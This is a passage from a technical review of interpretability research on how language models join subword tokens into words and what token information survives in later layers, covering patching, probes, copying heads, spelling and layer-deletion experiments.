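| Method | What counts as success | Layer in Llama 2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | The remaining layers can complete the word from this state | 2 |
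| Patchscopes | The model can repeat the word when it receives this state as an input | 5–7 |
| Logit lens on input embeddings | The state is closer to the word's embedding than to any other | 15 |

Patching is the least demanding test of the hidden state, because about thirty later layers can still process it. The state at Layer 2 may contain a distinctive mixture of "po" and "or" that doesn't yet resemble the embedding of "poor" but that later layers reliably turn into "poor". The logit lens involves no further layers, so the state must already line up with one particular vector, and nothing in the architecture requires a layer to store words in that form. Patchscopes falls in between, because the model processes the vector again, but from the first layer, which normally receives embeddings. The methods were also used on different words, with different numbers of pieces, so their layer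 numbers aren't strictly comparable.

The patching result is more relevant to the second premise than the lens result, because patching measures what the rest of the network can do with the state, while the lens shows when a researcher can read the word from it. The lens decodes the word less well after the middle layers, which Kaplan and colleagues tentatively attribute to the model shifting toward predicting the next token, but the word may still be there in a form that the lens doesn't detect.

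### Replacing the tokens with one vector

Removing the fragments is one way to test whether later layers can use the joined word. Kaplan and colleagues did this while giving Llama 2-7B new vocabulary entries without retraining it. For each word, they took the hidden state from the earliest layer where Patchscopes succeeded, converted it into an input embedding, and added it to the vocabulary as a single token. They then adjusted the new embeddings in a short training run, keeping the rest of the model fixed. The model now received one vector in place of several tokens, so no layer could use the fragments.

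The model did almost as well as before. On Wikipedia text, its most likely next token was correct 51.9% of the time, compared with 52.2% for the original model. When the researchers instead made the new embeddings by averaging those of the fragments, with the same adjustment afterwards, accuracy fell to 47.3%. The gap was much larger in Arabic, where accuracy was 53.2% with the joined vectors, 21.1% with the averages and 53.5% for the original model. The joined vector therefore contains nearly everything about these words that the model needs to predict text, and much more than the average of the fragments' embeddings does. The result applies only to words that the method could decode, which were a small minority in Arabic.

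Mehta and colleagues repeated the exercise in fourteen languages and included models from 2026. In most languages with non-Latin scripts, embeddings made from hidden states beat the alternatives, in several languages by about 20 points. In languages with the Latin alphabet, averaging the fragments did best, so a joined vector's success in those languages is weak evidence that joining matters. The team also tested four sizes of Qwen3.5, released in February 2026, on sorting sentences by topic in Amharic, Gujarati, Odia and Burmese. The models performed about as well as before, even though single vectors had replaced many of the token sequences in their input.

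These experiments show that later layers can work from one vector alone. In ordinary use, though, the fragments are still present at their own positions, and later layers might use them too.

### Removing the word from the network

To show that a model normally depends on the joined word, researchers have to remove the word while leaving the fragments in place. Kaplan and colleagues tried this on Llama 2-7B. They applied the lens to what each MLP adds to the residual stream and found that the whole word often appears there a few layers before it appears in the hidden state. They then split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and zeroed the MLP outputs that the lens decoded as the whole word. This affected about 5% of the layers, or one or two of the 32. The share of words they could decode from the hidden state fell from 85% to 18%. Zeroing the same number of MLP outputs at random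 had little or no effect.

That experiment still concerns decoding. To test use, they asked the model for the capitals of countries whose names they had split in two.

| Condition | Correct capitals |
|---|---|
| Country name as one token | 95% |
| Name split in two | 88% |
| Split, random MLP outputs removed | 74% |
| Split, MLP outputs carrying the name removed | 41% |

Removing the outputs that carried the name lowered the score by 47 points, compared with 14 for removing random ones. Something in those outputs therefore matters for answering the question, and the joined name is the most likely candidate. But setting an MLP's output to zero removes everything the MLP contributed at that position. An MLP that writes "France" may also write facts about France, including its capital, and part of the drop would then come from losing those facts. The researchers also chose the control layers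 at random, so these could be at depths where an MLP matters less. A stricter test would remove only the part of the output that points toward the country's name.

This result is also hard to reconcile with the work on canonicity. Busigin and Pinter removed MLP outputs from the same model one layer at a time. Removals beyond Layer 3 had little effect, and the split word's state near the end of the network kept a canonicity above 0.93. Kaplan and colleagues found that removing one or two outputs, in layers chosen for each word, made most words undecodable. Both findings can be right if only a small part of the state resembles the word's embedding, so that losing this part prevents the lens from decoding the word but barely changes the state as a whole. But then it is unclear why the model fails to recall so many capitals. The tasks differ, since one study used isolated words and the other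 a question about a fact, so running both measurements on the same words would help.

### Words spelled out in characters

A stricter version of the test comes from Yang and colleagues, who gave models whole questions as single characters, a form that the models would rarely have met in training. The researchers first measured how many of the original tokens the hidden states recover. With T as the set of distinct tokens in the normal version of a question, and P as the set of tokens that appear among the five closest embeddings at any character position in layer l, the recovery score is

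R(l) = |T ∩ P(l)| / |T|

A score of 1 means that every original token shows up somewhere in that layer. This is a loose definition because a token counts even if it shows up at a position unrelated to its own letters, so the researchers also ran a version that checks only the positions of a token's own characters. Scores dropped slightly, but the order of the models and the shape of the curves stayed the same. The curves were also similar when the researchers varied the number of closest embeddings they counted from one to twenty, and when they split words at random instead of into single characters.

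For the causal test they removed the recovered word from the hidden states. If h is the hidden state at one of a word's characters and w the word's vector in the output matrix, they replaced h by

h − ⟨h, w⟩ w

where ⟨h, w⟩ measures how far h extends along w. If w has length 1, this deletes exactly the part of h that points toward the word and leaves the rest alone. They did this at all of the word's characters, from some starting layer to the end of the network. Starting in early layers lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions substantially, and starting in later layers did little. In Llama-3.2-3B the early layers had recovered only about a quarter of the tokens, yet removing them caused a large drop, while removing the many tokens that became decodable later had hardly any effect. The researchers infer that the model uses the word early to make sense of the question and doesn't need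 it again.

This intervention is much more targeted than deleting an MLP's output, and it comes closer than any other experiment here to showing that models depend on the joined word. However, starting earlier also means intervening in more layers, so part of the drop could come from the amount of damage rather than its timing. Subtracting an unrelated word's vector over the same layers would have separated the two, but the researchers report no such control. They also used the input embeddings to find words and the output matrix to remove them. These are the same table in some models but separate in Qwen2.5-7B, so in that model they removed a different direction from the one in which they had found the word.

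Blocking attention among a word's characters, which had reduced the number of recovered tokens, also made the answers less accurate. Accuracy fell a lot when the block began in the early layers and much less when it began later. A further test, meant to check that the block doesn't simply break the model, applied it only to the letters of "France" in a question about the country's capital. The probability of "Paris" fell from 99.98% to 18%, with Rome at 17% and Berlin at 12%. The model still favored capitals but had largely lost the information about which country was meant. This is a single example, but it looks like a misreading of the country's name.

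### Robust behaviour without many recovered words

If models depend on recovering words, those that recover more of them should handle odd tokens better. This holds within model families but not across them. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, character input lowered Qwen2.5's accuracy by 24.5 percentage points at 1.5 billion parameters, 6.7 at 3 billion and 2.3 at 7 billion, and the larger models recovered more words in their early layers. Gemma 2 showed the same pattern.

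| Model | Normal accuracy on ARC-Easy | Points lost with characters | Highest recovery score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 96.8% | 3.5 | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6% | 2.3 | 54% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88.6% | 35.8 | 70% |
| Mistral-7B | 83.5% | 58.4 | similar to Qwen2.5-7B |

Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B recover words about equally well by this measure, yet Qwen is almost unaffected while Mistral drops to 25%, which is chance level with four answer choices. Yang and colleagues tried to explain the differences by model design but could not. The natural reading of Mistral's result is that recovering words isn't enough, because later layers must also be able to use them in this unusual form. Qwen's result is harder to explain, because its best layer recovers only 39% of tokens with five or more letters, yet it still answers nearly every question that it answers with normal tokens. Either it has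 joined the words in a form that the recovery score misses, or it can answer from partly joined fragments. Nobody has ruled out the second possibility, which would count against the premise.

*Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives broader evidence on behaviour. It tested three models on twenty benchmarks with the same text split into different tokens. With random splits, Qwen2.5-7B kept 93% of its normal score on average, Llama-3.1-8B 88% and OLMo-2-7B 73%. Finer splits generally lowered scores more, and with single characters the models kept 91%, 79% and 62%. These percentages overstate the weaker results, because a model that guesses on multiple-choice questions still keeps part of its score. On the harder version of ARC, for instance, OLMo fell from 77.0% to 32.4%, which is only a little above guessing but still counts as keeping 42%.

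Even so, a model that keeps nine-tenths of its score on tokens it never saw in training must be recovering the words somehow. How far this extends beyond English is less clear. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) reports that robustness varies widely with the language, the model and the task, and that it isn't simply a by-product of a stronger model.

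### Fluent answers and imitated typos

The three models in that comparison had all gone through instruction tuning, a later stage of training on pairs of requests and answers. When Zheng and colleagues gave character input to base models, which skip this stage, the output was garbled. One base model, asked for a recipe by someone who liked to host guests, began its answer "I aam glade tio hear". The answer was relevant to the request but badly misspelled.

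The researchers suspected that base models understand oddly split words but treat the odd tokens as typos and imitate them, because base models are trained to continue text in the style in which it began. To test this, they asked the base and tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B to repeat oddly split words and correct any typos. Both got more than 90% right. They then showed the models a real misspelling next to a correctly spelled word in odd tokens and asked which was misspelled. The base model was right 48% of the time and the tuned one 56%, compared with 50% for guessing. This fits the idea that both versions treat odd tokens as typos, though a model that was bad at the task would score the same.

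Further experiments on a smaller Llama model suggested that the robustness comes from separating the request from the answer. When tuned with a clear marker between the two, the model learned that its answer needn't resemble the request, and it replied fluently even if the marker was just the words "Question" and "Answer". Without any marker, the share of correctly spelled words fell from 79% to 7%.

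This complicates the second premise. The base model can repeat the words, so it has evidently recovered them, but its later layers also respond to something about the form in which the words were input. Those layers may still have access to the fragments. Alternatively, the fragments may have been joined slightly imperfectly, so that the joined vector resembles that of a misspelled word. In that case, the quirk would reach the output even if the later layers used only the joined word.

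### A stored lexicon or continuous composition

Researchers disagree about where the joined word comes from. Kaplan and colleagues describe a retrieval process in which attention gathers the fragments and the MLPs then look up the word in an internal lexicon. They rely on a view of MLPs as a kind of memory, where certain input patterns act as keys and each key retrieves a stored vector. Whole words appear in the MLPs' outputs before they appear in the hidden state, which fits this view. Busigin and Pinter argue that the MLP composes the word continuously. Their main evidence is a scaling test that gave a smooth result, but a lookup could also produce that result.

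The lookup and composition accounts differ less than their names suggest. Kaplan and colleagues call the model's lexicon "soft", meaning that the model combines several stored vectors to make a word and may store the same word in more than one layer. A lookup that blends many partial matches is hard to distinguish from composition. The model recovers prefixes before whole words, but this doesn't settle which account is right, since a lexicon could contain common prefixes.

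Invented words would be a better test. A lexicon can't contain a word that never occurred in training, whereas a general method of composition should produce a usable vector for any plausible sequence of fragments. It would favour composition if a model could repeat "nonwith" from one vector as reliably as a real word of similar length, and a lexicon if the model failed on invented words but succeeded on rare real ones. The answer would help explain the 22.6% of words that Patchscopes never recovered. If the model uses a lexicon, these words are missing from it, and later layers must handle them some other way.

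### A weaker and a stronger premise

The claim that later layers work from the joined word can mean either that they use it or that they use nothing else. The first reading is well supported for common English words. Replacing the fragments with a single vector causes almost no loss in performance, and removing the word in either of two quite different ways makes models worse at answering questions. Each removal experiment has a weakness in its controls, but the weaknesses differ. The removal experiments cover only models from 2023 and 2024, and work on newer models has so far tested replacement but not removal.

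The peripheral view needs the stronger claim, because otherwise information about the tokens could bypass the recognized word. Kaplan and colleagues found some evidence for this claim. In Layers 3 to 17 of Llama 2-7B, the last token of a split word attends less to the fragment before it than an ordinary single-token word attends to the token before it. But the difference reverses in six later layers, and they did not measure how much the following words attend to the fragments.

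Other results count directly against it. When Zheng and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B words as separate characters, its accuracy at counting letters rose from 66.5% to 73.5%, so the model was using the individual characters as well as the word they formed. The effect was larger for arithmetic. The tokenizer cuts long numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so 1000000 becomes "100", "000" and "0". Grouping the digits from the right, as people do with commas, raised accuracy on ten-digit sums from 36.5% to 70.2%. Regrouping would have made no difference if the early layers had turned each number into a representation that no longer depended on the grouping.

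## What token information remains after the early layers

Llama's accuracy at addition changed when the digits of the numbers were grouped differently, so some information about the tokens must remain after the model joins fragments together. The third premise is that little remains. A network could keep tokenization from affecting its concepts either by discarding the details of the tokens once it has the word, or by storing them in directions of the residual stream that it doesn't use to process concepts. There is evidence for both, but the evidence for separate directions is stronger.

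### Erasure at the last token

Llama 2-7B's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which means north or east. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) tested whether the hidden state at the last fragment still contains information about the earlier ones. They trained linear probes on hidden states from Llama 2-7B and Llama-3-8B. Each probe took the hidden state at one position and predicted a nearby token, from three places before to one place after. They trained a separate probe for each layer and distance, each on about 428,000 tokens of mixed text.

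They tested the probes on prompts about named subjects, such as "Mount Passel is in Antarctica", using only the 5,063 that Llama 2 completed correctly. At most positions, the probes' accuracy on the current and preceding tokens declined gradually through the layers. At the last token of a subject, it fell sharply within the early layers for all of these tokens. The same thing happened in 500 Wikipedia articles at the last token of words split into several tokens. When a subject was a single token, the probes still identified the preceding token almost every time, so the loss seems to accompany the joining of several tokens into one word or name.

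Seeing too few such sequences in training doesn't seem to explain why the probes failed. The sequences in subjects were about as rare in the training text as other sequences, and the effect remained when the researchers removed the few common ones.

Feucht and colleagues then turned the effect into a score for any sequence of n tokens from position p to position q. Let δ(t, i) be the drop, between Layer 1 and Layer 9, in the probability that the probe at position t gives to the correct token i places away:

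δ(t, i) = P₁(t + i) − P₉(t + i)

ψ(p, q) = [δ(q, 0) + Σ s(t, i) δ(t, i)] / (1 + 2n)

The sum covers every position t in the sequence and the distances i = −2 and −1. The sign s is +1 if the token at t + i is in the sequence and −1 if it comes before the sequence. A sequence scores high if its last position loses information about its own token, and if its positions lose information about earlier tokens in the sequence but keep information about tokens before it. In an article on Thelonious Monk, "dramatic" scored 0.58 and the arbitrary string ", and fast whole" scored 0.03 or less.

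The researchers cut documents into their highest-scoring segments to list the units that each model seemed to treat as words. From 500 Wikipedia articles, they got about 1,800 sequences for Llama 2, of which 44.9% were split words or named entities. They got about 900 for Llama 3, of which only 5% were. Many of the rest were phrases such as "by per capita income". These may be real units for Llama 3, which has four times as many tokens in its vocabulary, or they may be mistakes, and no independent list exists to check them against.

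The method also found only 1.6% of the split words in the Wikipedia text for Llama 2, and 0.2% or 0.3% when the researchers replaced Layer 9 in the formula with any of four other layers. These figures are low partly because the method kept only sequences it had picked out at least twice. Even so, erasure is a poor guide to whether a model has joined the tokens of a particular word, although it is clear as an average over thousands of words.

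### What a failed probe leaves open

A linear probe's failure to recover token information is weak evidence of "erasure", because it shows only that the information isn't in the directions the probe uses. These probes were trained on tokens of every kind. If the model stores the fragments of multi-token words in separate directions, a probe trained mostly on other tokens would miss them. Training a probe only on the last tokens of multi-token words would test this.

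The tokens also can't be completely lost, because the joined word implies them. In the Patchscopes test, Llama 2 wrote out "un", "h" and "appiness" from a single hidden state, so that state must have contained enough information to rebuild all three. But a state can lose the record of which split the model received when several were possible, and that record is what matters for token quirks. Feucht and colleagues used only canonical tokenization, so their probes can't show whether it survives. Canonicity comes closer to measuring this. The best-joined words in Busigin and Pinter's experiments had an average canonicity of 0.97, so a small trace of the split could remain.

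Erasure also happens mostly at the last position. The hidden state at "Star" in "Star Wars" doesn't show the sharp loss found at "Wars", and later positions can still attend to it. Kaplan and colleagues found that the last token of a word soon attends less to the fragments before it, but that finding doesn't cover attention from tokens after the word. Some heads deep in the network do attend to individual tokens from those later positions.

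### Two routes for copying

When a passage appears twice in a text, a model can complete the second occurrence by copying the first. Earlier research traced this ability to induction heads, which find where the current token occurred before and raise the probability of the token that followed it. A head that works token by token would be poorly suited to translation, because "pommes de terre" and "potatoes" split into different numbers of tokens. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that copy whole words.

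The researchers gave each model a string of random tokens, a name of several tokens, and then the same string again. At the end of the repeated string, just before the name should reappear, they saved the output of one attention head and patched it into a run in which the first half of the text was different. They measured how much the patch raised the probability of the name's second token, one step later. Suppose the name is "waxwing", split into "w", "ax" and "wing". A head that passes on only the next token would raise the probability of "w", while a head that passes on the whole word should also raise the probability of "ax". To find heads that copy single tokens, they replaced the name with random tokens and measured the probability of the first one.

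In four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters, the two tests mostly picked out different heads. The concept heads, which copy whole words, were mostly in the early-to-middle layers, while the token heads were more scattered and more common in late layers. The two kinds of head also attended to different tokens. For example, when Llama 2 was about to copy "windowpane", split into "window", "p" and "ane", its token heads attended to "window" and its concept heads to "ane", where the representation of the whole word should be.

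The researchers then disabled each group by replacing its outputs with their averages over ordinary text. They tested the models on lists of ten words followed by the same words or their translations, synonyms or antonyms. The table gives the results for Llama 2-7B.

| Task | Concept heads disabled | Token heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Accuracy falls | Little change |
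| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |
| Copying random tokens | Little change | Accuracy falls |

The model can copy English words by either route, so it can still copy them when one route is damaged. With 32 token heads disabled, Llama 2 paraphrased a sentence it would otherwise have copied, changing "in many cases have caught myself" to "I have caught myself many times". Llama 3 rewrote four lines of Python as a single line that did the same thing. Feucht and colleagues compare this to deep dyslexia, in which brain damage leaves people able to understand a written word but not to read it aloud; one patient read "canary" as "parrot".

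A further experiment suggests that the concept heads carry meanings that don't depend on spelling. The researchers took the outputs of the 80 strongest concept heads from a prompt that translated a word from Spanish to Italian, and patched them into a prompt that translated a different word from Japanese to Chinese. Llama 2 then often translated the Spanish word into Chinese, writing, for example, the Chinese for "child".

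Concept heads and token heads aren't completely separate, and some heads copy both words and single tokens. In OLMo 2, disabling concept heads also made the model worse at copying random tokens. In Pythia, disabling token heads damaged translation too. Feucht and colleagues aren't sure why, but they suggest that Pythia's two routes may not have fully separated because it trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, while the other models trained on at least 2 trillion. Some of OLMo 2's strongest concept heads scored high on copying single tokens earlier in training, which fits that suggestion.

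### Concept and token directions

If different heads copy meaning and written form, they may read them from different directions of the same hidden state. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, tested this on Llama 2-7B. A head's value matrix V determines what it reads from a hidden state, and its output matrix O determines how it writes the result to the residual stream. The product OV therefore describes everything the head does except where it attends. The researchers added up these products for the 80 strongest concept heads C, from whatever layers they came:

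L = Σ O(h) V(h), for every head h in C

The concept lens, L, is a sum over the concept heads. Multiplying a hidden state by L keeps the information those heads would copy from it and weakens the rest. The token lens is the same sum taken over the 80 strongest token heads.

They tried both lenses on analogies. If hidden states encode meaning in a regular way, the state for "Athens", minus "Greece", plus "China", should be closer to "Beijing" than to any other word in the task. The nearest word was correct 47% of the time with raw hidden states and 80% of the time with the concept lens. For capital cities, this matched the model's accuracy when the researchers gave it five worked examples and asked it directly. The token lens did better when the analogy concerned the form of a word, as in "coding" minus "code" plus "dance", which should give "dancing".

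Both lenses handled plural nouns, where "cows" differs from "cow" in meaning as well as spelling. Only the token lens handled the verb forms "search" and "searches", where the ending marks agreement with the subject and adds almost nothing to the meaning. On three grammatical tasks, though, neither lens beat a plain sum over all the heads in the model.

In Llama 2-7B, one head can read at most 128 of the 4,096 dimensions, but 80 heads together can cover all of them, and both lenses did, so neither picks out a smaller space. When the researchers kept only the 256 strongest directions of each lens, accuracy held up, so a sixteenth of the dimensions is enough for these tasks. That leaves ample space for meaning and written form to use separate directions, but the accuracy scores don't show how far the two sets overlap.

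Feucht and colleagues chose the concept heads by a copying test before they tried any analogies, so this division by direction isn't circular. Huang and Hahn (2025) go further in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, choosing no heads or tasks. Their method rotates a model's hidden states and divides the dimensions into groups to bring each state as close as possible to its nearest neighbour within every group. A group that holds one kind of information, such as the identity of the previous token, should take a limited set of values, so close neighbours should be common.

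They checked the result on GPT-2 by patching one group at a time and measuring whether the effect of a known piece of information was concentrated in a few groups. On a scale from 0 (evenly spread) to 1 (fully concentrated), their division averaged 0.71, compared with 0.56 for the best of five alternatives and 0.21 for a random division. The tests suggest that models tend to keep different kinds of information in different directions, but they didn't compare word meanings with written forms.

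### Where the letters come from

A token such as "orange" reaches the network as a single vocabulary entry, with no letters in it, but models can still spell such tokens. In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) gave four models three worked examples and asked them to spell tokens of five or more letters. Llama-3-8B spelled 94% of them perfectly, compared with 59% for Amber, which has a much smaller vocabulary.

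A token's spelling never depends on context, so its embedding could store it. Hiraoka and Inui trained a small neural network to predict each letter from the embedding alone. In three of the models, the network got the first letter right more than 80% of the time but did steadily worse on later letters. In Amber, it did poorly even on the first. The models themselves were much more accurate than the network, particularly on later letters, so they must get most of the spelling from somewhere else.

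The researchers then probed every layer at the position just before each letter. Probe accuracy was moderate in early layers, dipped, and then jumped at what they call a breakthrough layer, a little under halfway up the network in Llama 3. In three of the four models, attention to the word being spelled also peaked at that layer. This suggests that the model attends to the token in the middle layers and retrieves its letters there.

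The probes read the position that is about to produce the letter, so the breakthrough shows at which layer the letter's identity reaches that position. The model may store the spelling itself in weights at an earlier layer. Either way, the model is handling a token's spelling in the middle of the network, where we would expect only concepts if the layers were divided by depth into token processing and a protected conceptual core.

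### Why spelling is hard to learn

Ordinary text rarely mentions which letters a word contains, because readers can see them. Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues (2025), in *The Strawberry Problem*, argue that learning to spell from tokens is therefore like learning common-sense facts that people seldom write down. They trained small transformers on 19 artificial tasks, 12 of which required knowledge of letters, such as reversing a word or removing every "r". The words were random strings of fixed length, so the models couldn't rely on meaning.

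Skill with letters appeared suddenly and late in training, and even later when the vocabulary was larger or the tokens were longer. The table gives the training step at which it appeared for words of four letters.

| Parameters | 8,192 tokens in vocabulary | 16,384 tokens in vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | Not within 750,000 steps | Not within 750,000 steps |
| 45 million | 180,000 | 260,000 |
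| 150 million | 81,000 | 110,000 |

Cosma and colleagues explain the pattern with percolation, a theory of how separate links suddenly join into one network. The model learns the links between tokens and letters a few at a time, and a general skill appears once enough of them connect. Under this theory, the delay should grow with √(|V| · k), where |V| is the size of the vocabulary and k is the number of letters per token. Doubling the vocabulary should multiply the delay by about 1.4, and the factors in the table are 1.44 and 1.36.

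The models in these experiments are tiny, and current models train on far more text, including dictionaries and spelling lessons, so the experiments are better evidence about the shape of the learning curve than about what a large model eventually learns. They do show that a tokenizer can affect what a model learns about how words are spelled, which is different from what it learns about their meaning.

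### Counting the letters

The best-known test of this knowledge is to ask how many times "r" occurs in "strawberry". On *TASE*, the best models of 2025 came close to human accuracy on simple counting tasks but did badly on several that depended on the internal structure of words and characters. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports trials from November 2025 in which leading models answered the strawberry question correctly but failed on slight variations. Misspelling the word with an extra "r" and adding a parenthesis misled Google's Gemini. The paper also presents evidence that developers had trained recent models on the strawberry question. If so, a correct answer to it is weak evidence that a model can count letters in general.

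Those trials are hand-picked failures, so they show that errors are possible but not how common they are. They are also more than a year old, and newer models have replaced every model involved, so they don't show how well current models count letters.

Tokenization isn't necessarily the reason a model reliably fails to count letters. *CharBench* (2025), a benchmark of counting letters and locating them within words, found that the tokenization features it examined had no significant influence on performance and that other properties correlated with it more strongly. Success doesn't necessarily show that the model's hidden states contained the letters at the start, because the model may have first written the word out letter by letter, making each letter a separate token it could count.

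### How a model tracks the length of a line

Character counting is easier to study in a task that models do well, such as predicting line breaks. Much of the text they learn from has lines of a fixed width, so to predict a break, a model has to know how many characters the current line contains. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, does this.

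The embeddings contain the length of each token. In the first layer, several attention heads estimate the number of characters since the last line break by assuming about four characters per token, and correct for tokens longer or shorter than average. Heads in the next layer refine the estimate. After these two layers, a linear probe could account for 98.5% of the variation in the character count. The model represents the count as a position along a curve that lies almost entirely within six dimensions of the residual stream.

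Other heads compare the count with the width of earlier lines to compute how much room is left. About 90% of the way through the network, the model combines the remaining room with the length of the word it is planning to write. It represents these two quantities in nearly perpendicular directions, so a plane can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't.

Deleting the six dimensions in an early layer made the model much worse at predicting line breaks but hardly affected its other predictions. In one prompt, the line was already 42 characters long and the next word, "aluminum", was too long to fit. Changing only the character count represented in those dimensions changed whether the model broke the line. Showing that a model keeps different information in different directions requires this kind of test. In a small transformer trained only to break lines, *The learning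 dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* found that the corresponding dimensions had no effect on the output early in training and affected it more as the curve formed.

The count can also go wrong. The string "@@" marks positions in files that record changes to code, and some of the counting heads have learned to attend to it. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted it into ordinary prose without changing the length of the line, those heads attended to it as well as to the previous line break, and the model no longer predicted the next break correctly. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried disrupted the prediction much less. This isn't a token quirk, because the text itself changed. But a count that starts from the number of tokens could also shift if the same line were split into different tokens. Gurnee and colleagues don't report testing this.

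"When Models Manipulate Manifolds" suggests that "perception" is a better name than "detokenization" for what the early layers do. This fits the comparison defenders of the peripheral view often make between tokenization and eyesight. But the paper's findings also show the limits of that comparison, because Claude 3.5 Haiku carries a surface detail of the text through nearly the whole network and uses it together with the word it has planned.

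### Why tokens return at the output

Even if a model turned its input entirely into concepts, it would still have to write its answer in tokens. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) points out that language models assign probabilities to strings of tokens, although their users think in characters. One result is the prompt boundary problem, in which a prompt that ends partway through what would normally be a single token can produce a strange continuation. For example, ending a prompt with a space may lead to a worse answer, because the tokenizer usually attaches the space to the word that follows.

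The token information that returns in later layers is mostly about the next token rather than the input token. In the erasure study, probes at higher layers were worse at identifying the current and previous tokens and better at identifying the next one. This is expected given the late neurons that Elhage and colleagues found, which turn words back into tokens.

To write a word that spans several tokens, a model must keep track of the fragments it has already produced. When it chooses the next token of "northeastern" after "n" and "ort", it needs both the concept and how far it has got through this particular split. Information about the current tokens therefore has to reach the last layers whenever a model is in the middle of a word.

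### Which core the evidence allows

The third premise is false as stated. Much of the information about individual tokens becomes hard to read at the last position of a word, but it survives at the earlier positions, and attention heads in late layers use it to copy text exactly. Models also retrieve spellings about halfway through the network and use character counts near the end. A core defined as a range of layers would therefore have to exclude most of the layers that handle concepts. This is true whether or not those layers fall into the four stages some researchers have proposed.

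The evidence better supports a weaker premise, that token information persists but largely in directions that the processing of meaning doesn't need. The strongest support is that researchers can disable one kind of copying and leave the other mostly intact, and can remove a character count without disturbing other predictions. This support is narrow because the lenses come from a single 2023 model, the two copying routes in Pythia are entangled, and the tasks are limited to copying, translation, analogies and line breaks.

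Even when token and concept information lie in separate directions, a later layer can read both. The line-break circuit does this because the right choice depends on both the word and its length. A preference between two answers shouldn't depend on how the tokenizer split them, but these findings don't guarantee that the layers producing the preference ignore the token directions. Researchers could test this by changing a hidden state only along the token lens's directions while the model evaluates something, then checking whether its evaluation changes.

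## Whether a transformer's layers form separate stages

The peripheral view is easiest to defend if a model's layers form separate stages, with the first few joining tokens and a later group handling concepts. The best-known evidence for such stages comes from experiments that remove or reorder layers. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues removed single layers from four GPT-2 and four Pythia models without retraining them, so the residual stream passed unchanged from the layer before to the layer after. In a second test, they swapped two neighbouring layers.

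Models with a layer deleted or two layers swapped kept 72–95% of their original top predictions. That range evidently excludes the first layer, because deleting or moving it wrecked every model. Swapping the last two layers was nearly as bad in some models, though the GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions. Most layers in between mattered much less, and swapping two of them did less harm than deleting one.

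### The four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues proposed four stages to explain this pattern and looked for signs of each in 16 models from five families, ranging from 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

| Stage | Proposed work | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Joining nearby tokens into words and names | Attention to the preceding few tokens |
| Feature engineering | Building up features of meaning | How well a probe tells apart two senses of a word, such as a river bank and a robbed bank |
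| Prediction ensembling | Turning features into candidates for the next token | Number of neurons that promote particular tokens |
| Residual sharpening | Removing poor candidates | Number of neurons that suppress particular tokens, and the size of MLP outputs |

These measures rise and fall gradually. Attention to nearby tokens is strongest in the early layers and fades with depth, the word-sense probe does best near the middle, and neurons that promote tokens are most common about 85% of the way through the model. Lad and colleagues warn that the boundaries are approximate and that one layer may belong to several stages. They call the stages a hypothesis in the abstract of their NeurIPS 2025 paper, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*.

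Other work suggests that the middle layers are distinctive. *Transformer Stages* (Kowshik and Loftus, 2024) summarizes a study of five models by Emily Cheng and colleagues. In the middle layers, hidden states varied along more dimensions than in other layers, and probes recovered grammar and meaning more easily and surface features less easily. The pattern did not appear in untrained models or on random text, so it seems to reflect something the models learned about language. The middle layers may still contain the surface information that probes recovered less easily, as with erasure at a word's last token.

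### What deleting a layer measures

Deleting a layer shows how much the rest of the network depends on it, but not which part of its output the rest needs. Lad and colleagues regard the first layer as an extension of the embedding, which converts each token separately into a form that later layers can use, and they think tokens are joined just after it. They therefore don't attribute the collapse after deleting the first layer to a failure to join tokens, so this collapse, their most dramatic result, is weak evidence for a detokenization stage. The patching experiments by Busigin and Pinter are much better evidence because they isolate what joining contributes.

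The size of a deletion effect is also hard to interpret. Removing a layer may have a large effect because the layer would have added a lot, or because later layers react strongly to even a small omission. *Persistent Depth Ordering amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining* (Tao, Cheng and Xie, 2026) separates the two in six training runs of Pythia-160M. Bypassing a layer changed 29% of top predictions on average early in training and 37% by the end. Over the same period, the average contribution omitted by bypassing a layer grew from 39% to 59% of the size of the hidden state, while the output became slightly less sensitive to omissions of equal size.

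Tao and colleagues also found some evidence of a stable organization by depth. Across five training runs of larger models, layers that mattered more than others at one point in training tended to matter more later too, although the ranking drifted.

The apparent redundancy of middle layers also depends on the test. In *No Free Swap*, Garcia (2026) replaced one layer's weights with another's for all 276 pairs of layers in GPT-2 Medium. Layers 4 to 8 could replace one another with little effect, while any exchange with the first or last layer changed the output drastically, which agrees with Lad and colleagues. In Qwen3-8B, however, the similarity of layers' hidden states poorly predicted which layers could be removed. Removing the layer chosen by that similarity raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 9.6%, compared with 2.5% for the layer chosen by a swapping test.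 Lad and colleagues used the same kind of similarity to argue that layers fall into blocks, so the layers within one of their blocks may still do different work.

A hypothetical example shows why deletion can't establish that early layers only join tokens, or that middle layers are free of token effects. Two models label words from film reviews as praise or criticism. In both, an early layer joins a word's fragments and a middle layer gives the word a score. Each model answers "praise" if the score is above 0. "Superb" scores 5, "watchable" 1 and "dismal" −5.

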